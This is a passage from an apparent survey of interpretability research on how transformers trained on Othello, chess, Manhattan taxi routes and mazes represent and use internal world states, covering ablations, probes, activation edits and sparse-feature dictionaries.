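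The results were clearer without the 12 squares around the centre, where more neurons seem to serve several patterns at once. The table gives the averages for the other 48 squares.

| Effect on the move | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability (points) | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Probability below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
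| Below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons are selective, since the probability fell almost to zero ten times as often with the target pattern as with the control. When all 60 squares are included, the last row is 5.8% with the target pattern and 1.5% with the control.

But even with the target pattern, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in only one case in 13, and stayed above 10% in about two thirds of cases. If these neurons were the network's only way of recognising the pattern, and nothing else made the move legal, removing them should make the move about as unlikely as an illegal one. In one of the paper's examples, D1 had a logit of 8.6 and illegal moves had about 2.2, so the average fall of 1.85 would close less than a third of the gap. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms for predicting these moves that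 they haven't found.

Some of the shortfall may have a more ordinary cause. The positions exclude the control pattern but apparently not the other patterns, at least 13 of them, that make the same square legal. When one of these was present, the move was still legal and should have kept its probability. A stricter test would use only positions where the target pattern alone makes the move legal. The neurons in layer 7 may also have suppressed the move less after its logit fell. Because the list of neurons depends on the trees, neurons that contribute to the pattern but have poor trees would have remained active.

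The ablation's effect does not show up in the most common measure of success, under which a prediction is right if the *K* moves with the highest logits are the *K* legal ones. By that measure, predictions were still right in 99.8% of cases after the ablation, because a weakened legal move usually still ranks above every illegal one.

### Moves that come before the board

Late in the game, the network often has the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, although the account so far assumes that it finishes the board before it detects patterns. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports that the legal moves start to come first at about move 30 and do so more often as the game goes on. To read the moves from an early layer, the paper applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream there, skipping the later layers.

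Requiring all 64 squares to be right could have caused this result, so Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg repeated the test with easier standards. In one version, 90% of the squares had to be right. In another, only the squares that make the legal moves legal had to be right, which for the move D2 would be D2, D3 and D4. The model still often got the legal moves right before it got the required squares right.

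Late in the game, however, the test is easy to pass without the full board state. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move. When every empty square is legal, a list of them is a perfect prediction, and the network has that list after the first attention layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that the network may combine emptiness with other simple facts, such as whether a square is on the edge or surrounded by the mover's discs.

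Reading moves from early layers is also less straightforward than it looks. Here is how often the top prediction is illegal when one applies the unembedding matrix after each layer:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal top prediction (%) | 21.5 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

After layer 0, the top move is already legal in almost four out of five positions, well before the pattern neurons contribute. An untrained network has an error rate of 85.6%. Some of this early accuracy may come from the unembedding matrix rather than from legal moves computed in layer 0. In the 6 × 6 network of *othello gpt 1*, the unembedding vector for A1 points in nearly the same direction as "A1 is empty" and "B2 is yours", and away from "C3 is yours". Applying it to the stream therefore adds the evidence for the first two facts and subtracts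 the evidence for the third, which is a rough test of whether A1 is legal. If Othello-GPT's unembedding vectors are similar, a partly computed board would be enough to produce many legal moves.

That would still be a shortcut, and Lin and colleagues saw signs of others. Illegal moves next to an occupied square tend to have higher logits than other illegal moves, as one would expect if part of the network only checked for a neighbouring disc. Every legal move has a neighbouring disc, but so do many illegal moves. They also found neurons, such as L0N18, that respond mainly to how many moves the players have made rather than which moves. These neurons seem to get their signal from the learned position vectors.

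A program that worked out the board and applied the rules would not need the move number. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network uses it to adjust the probabilities it gives to moves, since edge and corner moves are impossible at the very start of the game and more common later. They didn't test this. The neurons might instead help track the board, for instance by correcting for attention that is spread more thinly as the list of moves grows.

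The one-layer network in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* may have only shortcuts, since it doesn't use its board for predictions. Othello-GPT does use its board, even late in the game, so it has shortcuts alongside its main method of predicting moves from the board. To reconcile these findings, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that the network may have several circuits for predicting moves, or that it may make a quick guess in the early layers and use the board to improve it later.

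### A detour around layer 6

Maar came across another complication by accident. Layer 7 adds its attention output $a_7$ to the stream $x_6$ that it receives from layer 6, and its MLP reads the sum. Maar replaced $x_6$ in this sum with $x_0$, the stream after layer 0, but let the attention heads read the normal stream:

$$x_6+a_7\;\longrightarrow\;x_0+a_7 .$$

This removes everything that layers 1 to 6 wrote, except what the heads of layer 7 copied from it. The network still predicted legal moves well, even though the pattern neurons are mostly in layers 4 to 6. In 1,024 games, the top prediction was illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% in the normal network. The F1 score for the full set of legal moves fell from 0.993 to 0.961.

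Layers 1 to 6 still matter, because the attention heads read their results. The experiment shows that these results can reach the output in two ways. They can stay in the residual stream until the end, or a head in layer 7 can read them and write them again, and the second way is almost enough by itself. The eight heads have 64 dimensions each, 512 in total, which is more than enough for 60 scores. This fits Nanda's early measurements, in which the MLPs of layers 5 and 6 and the attention of layer 7 contributed most to separating legal moves from illegal ones.

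The order "first the board, then the moves" still holds after this result, but the last step becomes harder to trace. Multiplying a pattern neuron's write weights by a move's unembedding vector gives only the neuron's direct effect on that move. Its effect through layer 7's heads depends on their OV matrices and on where they attend, and layer 7's MLP then reads all of it. Maar also tried averaging out later layers at early positions and early layers at late positions, but this hurt the network's performance much more.

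### How often the network breaks the rules

Estimates of Othello-GPT's error rate range from 0.007% to more than 10% because they measure different things. The lowest figures are for the model's top prediction, such as 0.01% from Li and colleagues and 0.06% from Garg, whose games included unmarked passes.

Cao and colleagues had the network play 1,000 games by itself, sampling each move from the network's own probabilities, so that a move with a probability of 1% had a 1% chance of being played. Of these games, 115 contained an illegal move.

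Their figure of 7.1% for move 58 comes from a separate calculation. The caption of their graph calls it a next-move probability, but the appendix defines the curve as

$$1-\prod_{t'\le t}\left(1-p_{t'}\right),$$

where $p_{t'}$ is the total probability of all illegal moves at move *t′*. By that definition, 7.1% is the chance that the game has gone wrong at any point so far, which works out at about 0.13% per move. The 1,000 games support this reading. If the illegal share had climbed steadily to 7.1% at a single move, the moves before it would also have had shares of several percent, and far more than 115 games should have contained an illegal move. The curve lies below the 11.5% from the games partly because it leaves out positions where a player has to pass.

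A cumulative curve rises even if the network is equally reliable throughout, so the 7.1% isn't evidence that it makes illegal moves more often late in the game. It may well do so, since its record of the board is worse by then, but we would need the separate values of $p_{t'}$ to show this.

The low and high figures are compatible. If ten legal moves have a probability of 9.98% each and the other 50 squares share the remaining 0.2% equally, each illegal move has a probability of 0.004%. That is about 2,500 times less than a legal move, so the top prediction is legal. But sampling from these probabilities produces an illegal move once in 500 moves on average, and the chance of at least one over 58 moves is 11%. The chance of sampling an illegal move is the sum of the probabilities of all illegal moves, while the top prediction is illegal only if one of them is more probable than every legal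 move.

Cao and colleagues trained their linear probes for illegal moves on real games in which one move had been replaced with an illegal one. Using the stream after layer 5, the probes classified moves as legal or illegal with 89% accuracy. When they also had to identify the broken rule, their accuracy was 78%, compared with 25% for guessing.

They were worst at detecting moves onto occupied squares, with an F1 score of 0.64, even though the network computes which squares are empty earlier and more reliably than the rest of the board. This is probably because the record marks a square as occupied whether someone has played there once or twice, so a second disc changes it very little. The training games never contained such a move, so nothing in training taught the network to detect one.

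## Street maps, chess boards and mazes

A network that predicts turns through a city has to learn much more than the short rules of Othello, because it needs the street layout as well as the traveller's position. Two studies of one such network, trained on routes through Manhattan, reached very different conclusions about what it had learned.

### A map drawn from behaviour

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gives an origin, a destination and one of eight compass directions for every move. The networks never receive the map. To predict a legal move, a network has to compute which intersection the route has reached and which streets leave it.

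The most accurate network has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, and was trained on 91 million random walks. Nearly all of its top predictions were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection with 99% accuracy.

Vafa and colleagues argue that checking one move at a time is too lenient. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without recording anything about the board, because columns are rarely full. Longer continuations are a harder test. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same continuations, while routes that end in different states should allow different ones. Vafa and colleagues call the first property compression and the second distinction.

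The compression test used 30 continuations sampled after one route in each pair. The pair failed if the network gave any move in those continuations a probability of 1% or less after the other route. The network trained on random walks scored at least 0.99 for distinction but only 0.50 for compression.

Vafa and colleagues also had the network produce 6,400 routes and drew the map that these routes implied. It had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one. They also tested detours by giving each of the network's moves a 75% chance of being replaced with the legal move it rated lowest, and only 51% of the resulting routes were valid. They concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

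The comparison with random errors rules out isolated mistakes, but not the possibility that the network loses track of its position. A driver who has a perfect map but is wrong about the current corner will make a series of turns that fit some other corner. Anyone who draws those turns from the true corner will draw streets that don't exist.

### Looking for the map inside

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same network, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection *v*, they averaged the residual stream over many visits to get $c_v$, and then subtracted the average over all intersections:

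$$u_v=c_v-\bar c .$$

To read the taxi's position, they found the average closest to the current stream. This worked best at layer 18, where, for 99.6% of intersections, it was correct on at least 90% of visits.

They then tested whether the network uses this record by "teleporting" the taxi. They chose two intersections, *X* and *T*, that are both one move from the destination but require different moves to get there. When the taxi reached *X*, they edited the stream at layer 11:

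$$x' = x+1.5\,u_T-1.5\,u_X .$$

The edit succeeded if it made the network's top prediction the move that leads from *T* to the destination. In 200 trial cases this happened 93% of the time, compared with 8% for edits with random intersections and never without an edit. Over all 24,877 suitable cases, the edit worked at least once for 99.3% of the testable intersections, and more than half the time for 94.0%. The second figure is more informative because a single success is easy to achieve.

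Edits using directions from linear probes worked less well than the others, succeeding at most 59% of the time, even though the probes read the position with 98% accuracy. A direction that reads a position well can therefore be poor for editing it.

Beckmann and colleagues first applied the network's output matrix to each intersection's average activation at layer 31 and counted every move with a probability above 1% as legal. This gave exactly the right set of moves for 99.4% of intersections. It shows that an intersection's average activation implies which streets leave it, but not where they lead.

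They used two tests for that. In the steering test, they replaced the activations for the earlier part of a route with averages, added one intersection's direction, and fed the network a move. Then they checked which intersection's direction grew most at layer 18. Across 8,934 streets, the correct next intersection ranked first in 76.6% of cases and in the top five in 93.3%. In the probing test, they trained one linear probe per compass direction to predict the next intersection from the stream during ordinary routes. The probes were right 89.2% of the time for starting intersections they hadn't been trained on.

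The steering test is better evidence about the network's mechanism, because the network itself has to compute the next intersection. A probe could partly rely on geography, for example by learning that a move north usually leads to the nearest intersection to the north. But the steering test can miss streets that a network has learned. In two smaller networks trained on the same kind of routes, the correct intersection was in the top five only 39.7% and 17.5% of the time, although both predict routes better than the large one. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that a single earlier position gives these networks too little input.

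### Position and direction

TaxiGPT finds its position mainly from its records of earlier positions. Beckmann and colleagues removed the position signal from what the attention heads could read at earlier moves. On routes of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection then fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the signal at only the most recent earlier move raised accuracy to 60.0%, keeping it at six moves gave 91.7%, and keeping it at twenty gave 99.2%. Removing the same number of random dimensions instead did not change accuracy.

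This resembles the way Othello-GPT copies owners forward, and it raises the same problem of depth. The position is readable at layer 18 even after dozens of moves, so the network can't be handling one move per layer. Early layers might estimate the position roughly by adding up the moves, since on a regular grid three moves north and two east lead to the same place in any order. Later layers could then correct the estimate. The directions for the intersections encode latitude and longitude very accurately by layer 6, but nobody has shown that the network uses coordinates this way.

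To choose among the legal moves, the network uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They sorted positions into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination. If group *k* has the bearing $\theta_k$ and the average stream $\mu_k$, the compass is the plane that contains these two weighted sums:

$$A=\sum_{k}\mu_k\cos\theta_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad B=\sum_{k}\mu_k\sin\theta_k .$$

The angle of the stream in this plane gives the bearing, with a median error of 18.1°. When Beckmann and colleagues set the angle, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction with the same median error. When they removed the plane, at least 99.5% of moves remained legal, but the share of routes that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. An overall accuracy score wouldn't show that the network can follow the streets without representing where its destination is.

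### How a good map produces bad routes

The incoherent map was built from unusually hard routes. Their destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. The network still reached 81% of the destinations, and 8.5% of routes contained an illegal move. Of the illegal moves, 57% occurred when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary routes meet both conditions.

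Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to overlapping directions. The stream has 1,600 dimensions, but 90% of the variance among the 4,516 intersection directions lies in just 244 of them, and the angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour averages only 48°. Let *w* be the strength of the signal for the true intersection *T*, and let *r* be the rest of the stream, apart from the overall average. With all directions scaled to length 1, the reading for another intersection *n* is

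$$w\,(\hat u_T\cdot\hat u_n)+r\cdot\hat u_n .$$

If the cosine between the two directions is 0.65, intersection *n* receives 65% of the true signal. At a signal strength of 500, noise has to add 175 before *n* looks more likely than *T*; at 250, it has to add only 88. The signal weakens when the destination is far away or the route is unusual, and noise grows with the number of moves.

Most mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. They grouped the intersections by their legal moves, which gave 104 groups, and 91% of the directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. A network that confuses two intersections with similar directions will therefore usually still make a legal move, and it can then recover its position from the earlier moves.

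The table shows what happened just before 1,681 illegal moves. The last column shows how much the probability of illegal moves fell when Beckmann and colleagues removed the noise from the position signal at layer 18.

| Type of failure | State of the position signal | Share | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | A wrong but somewhat similar intersection is strongest | 24.7% | 80% |
| Silent slip | The right intersection is strongest, but others add illegal moves | 23.9% | 90% |
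| Full corruption | An unrelated intersection is strongest | 28.7% | 63% |
| Give-up slip | A signal to stop the route is active, and noise is high | 16.2% | 74% |

Another 6.0% were unlucky draws, in which the network gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.1%, and 0.5% didn't fit any type. Strengthening the true signal also helped. For full corruption, it achieved a reduction of 75% and worked better than clearing the noise.

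These repairs show that the later layers choose legal moves once the position signal is clean. They are weaker evidence that overlap caused the problem, because each repair relies on the researchers knowing the true position. The smaller networks give some reason to doubt that overlap was the cause, since their intersection directions overlap slightly more than TaxiGPT's but they lose their position only about a third and a sixth as often. They also trained for six passes over the data instead of one, so a stronger or cleaner signal may matter more than the amount of overlap.

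Position doesn't explain every failure either. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position after every move, the share of hard routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detour routes still failed, either because the edit was too weak or because something else also went wrong.

The poor compression score has a partly different explanation. In all 146 pairs of routes, the network's record gave the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, but 94 pairs still failed the test because of errors in the continuations. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The typical continuation grew from 17 moves to 85, so 30 of them contained about 2,550 moves, all of which had to pass. If one move in 1,000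 failed at random, 92% of pairs would fail.

The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Vafa and colleagues define recovering the world model as accepting exactly the legal sequences, and TaxiGPT doesn't do that. Beckmann and colleagues test whether the network distinguishes the intersections and connects them correctly, and it largely does. Their result doesn't extend to the networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest paths and noisy shortest paths, where only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, respectively, met the 90% standard and the street probes were right at most 23.5% of the time. Both networks also scored no more than 0.10 for compression, so the behavioural tests ranked the three networks sensibly.

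The work on TaxiGPT traces the world state only as far as activations. During a route, the stream contains the current intersection and the bearing of the destination. The streets are the same on every route, so the street map must be stored in the weights, but nobody has found where. The only weight matrix that Beckmann and colleagues interpret is the output matrix, in their test of legal moves. Their edits to earlier positions show that attention carries the location forward, but they don't identify the heads responsible or the neurons that combine an intersection with "north" to get the next intersection.

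### Networks trained on human games

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on both Othello networks from *Emergent World Representations*. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and its distinction scores were 0.65 for precision and 0.27 for recall.

The zero is less conclusive than it looks. The test counts any move with a probability below 1% as rejected, but in human games a legal move's probability can reasonably depend on how the position came about, since the earlier moves reveal something about the players. The detour test is better evidence because it checks only whether moves are legal. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, 66% of the championship network's games were valid. About 45% of 60-move games contain at least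 one replacement at that rate, so roughly three quarters of the games with a replacement went wrong. When the chance was raised to 10%, only 5% of the network's games were valid. The network trained on random games never fell below 96%.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that championship Othello provided too few games, and trained networks on 16 million human chess games. The networks read each game one character at a time, in standard notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The 8-layer network made legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer network did so 99.8% of the time.

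Karvonen's linear probes sorted each square into 13 classes, one for each type of piece in each colour and one for empty squares. As with Othello, the probes treated pieces as "mine" or "yours". They got 99.1% of squares right in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. A chess probe in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) did almost as well when the test left out empty squares and pieces that hadn't moved, so these easy squares don't account for the high scores.

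To edit the network's internal board, Karvonen picked a piece the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the residual stream. Only about 41% of the moves the network made before the edit would have been legal with the piece gone. After the edit, 90.4% of moves were legal in the smaller network and 92.0% in the larger. The edit was less precise than the best edits in Othello-GPT, because it still left some moves illegal and also blurred the record of other pawns.

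The probes reached their best accuracy at layer 6 of the smaller network, but didn't reach a similar accuracy in the larger one until layer 12. If computing the board took a fixed number of steps, the larger, deeper network could also have finished by layer 6 and used its remaining layers to choose a move. Spreading the work over more layers fits the idea that the network keeps correcting a provisional board, but two networks aren't enough to establish this.

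Karvonen also found that the networks estimate the players' skill. A linear probe distinguished weak players from strong ones with about 90% accuracy, and adding a direction for skill to the networks' activations made them win more often. Skill is information about the game that isn't on the board, so this finding supports the objection to the compression test.

These results establish the chess board as a record that the network uses, but they don't identify the components that compute it. Mei, in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, a 2025 workshop paper, takes up that question and proposes an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style network trained on game transcripts computes the position. (Leela Chess Zero, the network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), doesn't face this problem because it receives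 the board as input.)

### Mazes

Researchers have traced transformers' internal representations of mazes back to the weights. The models receive a randomly ordered list of connections between neighbouring cells, then a start and a target, and must produce the path between them.

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained linear probes to find a maze's walls from the residual stream at a single position, the marker that opens the path. In their better network, the probes reconstructed most of the maze and were most accurate at layer 2. They also found an "adjacency head" in layer 5, which attends mainly to cells one step from the current cell in that particular maze. They chose heads to study by direct attribution and left ablations for later, so the evidence about this head is only correlational.

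In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) traced how two six-layer networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, record the connections between maze cells. Each connection takes up four tokens: a cell, an arrow, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. In layer 0, some heads attend from the semicolon to the two cells, which are one and three tokens back. The semicolon's position then holds a record of the whole connection.

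In Stan, three of the eight heads in layer 0 do this, and they divide the cells like the squares of a chessboard. Head 3 attends mostly to cells of one colour, and heads 5 and 7 to cells of the other. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so the heads can collect both ends of a connection whichever one comes first.

Spies and colleagues found the cause of this pattern in the QK matrices. For a semicolon at position *t* and a cell *c* at position *s*, two parts of the attention score explain most of it:

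$$e_{;}^\top W_{QK}\,e_c\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_t^\top W_{QK}\,p_s .$$

The first is large for cells of the head's own colour. At every fourth position, the second is large for places one or three back, so it directs attention to the right connection. The OV matrices show the same chessboard pattern, with each head writing longer vectors for cells of its own colour.

To check the result independently, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, on the stream after layer 0. In Terry, one feature marked each connection. In Stan, each connection had its own feature plus a general one shared by all connections. They then calculated what the heads should write for each connection,

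$$\sum_{h}\sum_{c} a^h_c\,W^h_{OV}\,e_c ,$$

where $a^h_c$ is the average attention from head *h* to cell *c*. The results pointed in nearly the same directions as Stan's features, once Spies and colleagues subtracted 0.6 times the general feature. They chose that number to get the best match, which makes the agreement a little less impressive. A second test didn't depend on it. They replaced each head's output with its average for mazes without the connection, and the features that responded were those for the cells that the head attends to.

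This account is incomplete. After position 100, Stan's heads attend five and seven places back, to the cells of the previous connection, which the basic account doesn't predict. In Terry, all four heads in layer 0 help record the connections, but their weights don't clearly show how the heads divide this work. Terry's features are cleaner than Stan's, so a model can have clean features without having a clean circuit.

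Edits confirmed that the networks use the record. Switching on the feature for a connection that wasn't in the maze could make Terry route its path through that connection. Switching a connection off worked less often. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection exists than on the absence of such signs. The tests may also have been unequal, because removing a connection meant starting from a maze with one more than usual, and Stan can't solve mazes with that many connections. When the researchers added the extra connection inside the network instead of in the input, Stan used it correctly in 35% of cases. Its difficulty with these mazes therefore comes at least partly from the longer input, which its position vectors weren't trained for.

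Nobody has traced how either network computes a path from the connections. This is the harder half of the problem, and solving it would require following the computation through the later layers.

### How the update rule changes the difficulty

In all these networks, researchers can read the state with simple linear methods and change the predictions by editing it, but the state doesn't always have the form they expect. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* reports that an eight-layer network trained on Sudoku solutions organises its state by rows, columns and boxes rather than cell by cell.

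How far anyone has traced the computation varies much more, and it depends largely on how each step changes the state.

| State | What a step in the input gives | Change to the state | Furthest point of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze connections | Both cells | Add a connection | Heads and weights in layer 0 |
| Empty squares in Othello | The square played | Mark it as occupied for good | Heads, neurons and weights in layer 0 |
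| Position in Manhattan | A compass direction | Look up the next intersection | Directions in the stream |
| Chess board | The piece and its new square | Clear the old square, fill the new one | Directions in the stream, and Mei's proposed algorithm |
| Owners in Othello | The square played | Flip discs along up to eight lines | Approximate copying by heads, and a few neurons |

In the two cases traced most clearly to the weights, a single layer of attention can build the state by adding the tokens' separate contributions. In the other three, a token's effect depends on the current state. "North" leads to a different intersection from each corner. "Nf3" puts a knight on f3, but the network needs the current board position to determine which square the knight left.

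Chess, Othello and the Manhattan street map differ in how much of the state an update involves. A chess move usually changes only two squares. An Othello move can flip many discs, and whether each one flips depends on the other discs in its line. In the Manhattan map, the state is just the current position, and the complete update rule is a table of 9,846 entries, one per street.

That makes Manhattan a promising place to trace a changing state down to the weights. A program can test on every street whether a proposed set of heads and neurons computes the next intersection, whereas no one can test an explanation of Othello's flips on every board. TaxiGPT's 1.5 billion weights are an obstacle, but the smaller networks represent the intersections just as well with less than a quarter of the dimensions.

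## Replacing layers with sparse features

A probe can find only what researchers train it to look for. With the wrong labels, it can miss even a board state that the network represents linearly, as Li and colleagues' first probes did. Studying individual neurons requires no labels, but one neuron may serve several purposes. Researchers have therefore tried using learned features instead of probes or neurons. They train a second, wider network to reconstruct the first network's activations or imitate one of its layers, with only a few features active at a time. They then work out what the features mean.

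### Two kinds of dictionary

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions. The standard version computes

$$f(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat x=W_d\,f(x)+b_d ,$$

where $f(x)$ lists how active each feature is and the columns of $W_d$ are the features' directions. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1 .$$

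The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most features to zero.

An autoencoder describes what the activations contain, but not how a layer computed them. Tracing a feature after an MLP back to features before it still means going through 2,048 neurons, and the strength of each connection changes with the input. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the layer itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), define it as

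$$z(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \operatorname{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x)+b_{\text{dec}},$$

and train it to minimise

$$\lVert \operatorname{MLP}(x)-\operatorname{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z(x)\rVert_1 .$$

Each feature reads one direction, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and writes another, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The contribution of feature *i* to the input of feature *j* in a later layer is then

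$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}}\;\underbrace{\big(w^{i}_{\text{dec}}\cdot w^{j}_{\text{enc}}\big)}_{\text{fixed}} .$$

The fixed part is a virtual weight between two features. If it is 0.5 and feature *i* has an activation of 3, feature *j* receives 1.5; in a game where *i* is inactive, it receives nothing. An attention head can also carry the effect from position *s* to position *t*, in which case the contribution is

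$$A_{t,s}\,z_i(x_s)\,\big(w^{j}_{\text{enc}}\cdot W_{OV}\,w^{i}_{\text{dec}}\big).$$

Researchers can therefore trace a connection through any number of MLP layers by multiplying weights, as they do for the attention heads of layer 0. The attention shares still depend on the input. A large fixed part of the connection between two features does not matter in practice if the features are never active together.

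Dunefsky and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 small without first reading the texts that activated each feature. For one feature, the connections led back to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons between citations, and when they read the texts, they found that it does.

### Looking for the board without labels

An early test on Othello was discouraging. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) trained their own Othello network and an autoencoder with 1,024 features. Linear probes could detect 180 combinations of a square and its contents well, but individual autoencoder features could do this for only 9 of them, all empty squares. Changing the autoencoder and using a different layer later raised the count to 33.

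The network in that test was weak, with about 5% of its predictions illegal, but the training objective may also have contributed to the poor result. Describing the board square by square takes 64 active features. A single feature for a run of five white discs can replace five of these, and Huben and colleagues found such a feature. The penalty on activity can therefore favour features for combinations of squares even if the network stores each square separately.

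In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used the original Othello-GPT and a chess network, training more than 500 autoencoders for each. They scored them in two ways. *Coverage* takes each fact *g* from a list *G*, such as "there is a disc of this colour on D3", finds the feature that detects it best, and averages the F1 scores:

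$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{i,\tau}F_1\big(\mathbf 1[f_i>\tau f_i^{\max}],\,g\big).$$

Here $\tau$ sets how active a feature must be, relative to its maximum, to count as on. *Board reconstruction* allows several features per fact. On 1,000 games, they collected the features that are right about a fact at least 95% of the time when they fire. On another 1,000 games, they predicted the fact whenever any of its features fired, then computed the F1 score for the whole board. Here are the best results:

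| | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Together, the Othello features nearly determine the board, but few of them represent a single square. A feature that is never wrong when it fires but catches only 35% of the cases has an F1 score of 0.52. Such a feature might fire only when D3 and D4 are both "yours". This makes tracing harder, because there may be no single feature for the owner of D3, and explaining it would then require following many related features. The scores also depend on the list of facts, so they don't count features that represent facts nobody thought to include.

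Autoencoders may be more useful for finding such features than for recovering a known board. *How GPT learns layer by layer* favors them over probes for this reason, and reports that early layers encode static properties such as the edges of the board, while deeper layers track changes to the discs. Autoencoders can also make a known signal clearer. Cao and colleagues applied their label-free detector of illegal moves to eight kinds of autoencoder. With the best one, the detector ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 75% of the time, compared with 68% when applied directly to the residual stream.

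### One position, traced through features

He et al. went from finding features to connecting them. In their six-layer network, they trained a separate dictionary on the output of every attention and MLP layer, because these outputs add up to the residual stream. The features included all the types that probes had found: the latest move, the owners of discs, empty squares and legal moves. This is consistent with the count of 9, because finding every type of feature is easier than finding one for every square. They then traced features backwards without patching, using the OV matrices and their approximate direct contributions.

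Their main example is the area around D3 at move 8, when White plays B4 and flips C3. Question marks are squares that play no part:

```
      before       after White B4
      2 3 4        2 3 4
  B   ? ? .        ? ? W
  C   B B ?        B W ?
  D   W B W        W B W
  E   ? ? B        ? ? B
```

The most active feature in the attention output of layer 2 represents who owns squares C2, C3, D2, D3, D4 and E4. Its three largest contributors each come from a different position in the move list. In this table, as elsewhere, "mine" refers to the player about to move, whereas He and colleagues label owners from the point of view of the player who has just moved.

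| Squares | Source | Owner at the source | Head | Owner after move 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2 | Move 6 | Yours | 5 | Yours |
| C2, D3, E4 | Move 7 | Yours | 2 | Mine |
| C3, D4 | Move 8 | Yours | 5 | Yours |

The disc on D3, for example, stays black but changes from "yours" to "mine", so head 2 has to reverse the disc's label. Heads 2 and 5 thus work like Othello-GPT's odd and even heads. In each row, the head shown supplies 105% to 113% of the total contribution, and the other heads add almost nothing.

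The model can't work out the colour of C3 by copying alone, because the disc there has just changed colour. An MLP feature in layer 1 had already recorded the flip, and He and colleagues traced that feature to three attention features in layer 0. These retrieve the discs played at moves 6, 7 and 8, which lie on one diagonal: White on D2, Black on C3 and White on B4. The MLP apparently combines the three with a logical "and".

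This is one of the few flips that anyone has traced from the moves to the recorded owner, but the rule can't be complete, because its three features give the player who placed each disc rather than the player who owns it now. If Black's move to C3 had also flipped D2, the same players would have placed the same three discs, but White's B4 would not have flipped C3 along this diagonal.

The three contributors in the table account for only a small part of the layer-2 feature's activation, though most of the other contributors have similar meanings. To check their way of dividing credit through an MLP, He and colleagues compared it with patching for 180 features. The two methods' lists of the five most important contributors had an average overlap of 0.68, which is roughly the value when four of the five agree. They studied particular inputs and claim "no universal understanding of Othello-GPT".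 Even in this small network, they count about 1,000 active features in each residual stream, too many to cover every position by hand.

### Almost no loss on a smaller board

If a dictionary loses some of the network's ability, a puzzling feature could come from either the network or a bad dictionary. Zhang tried to remove this doubt with the 6 × 6 board. For each position, Zhang took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves, and 99.62% of them were legal. With a transcoder or autoencoder of 8,192 features inserted at one layer, accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%.

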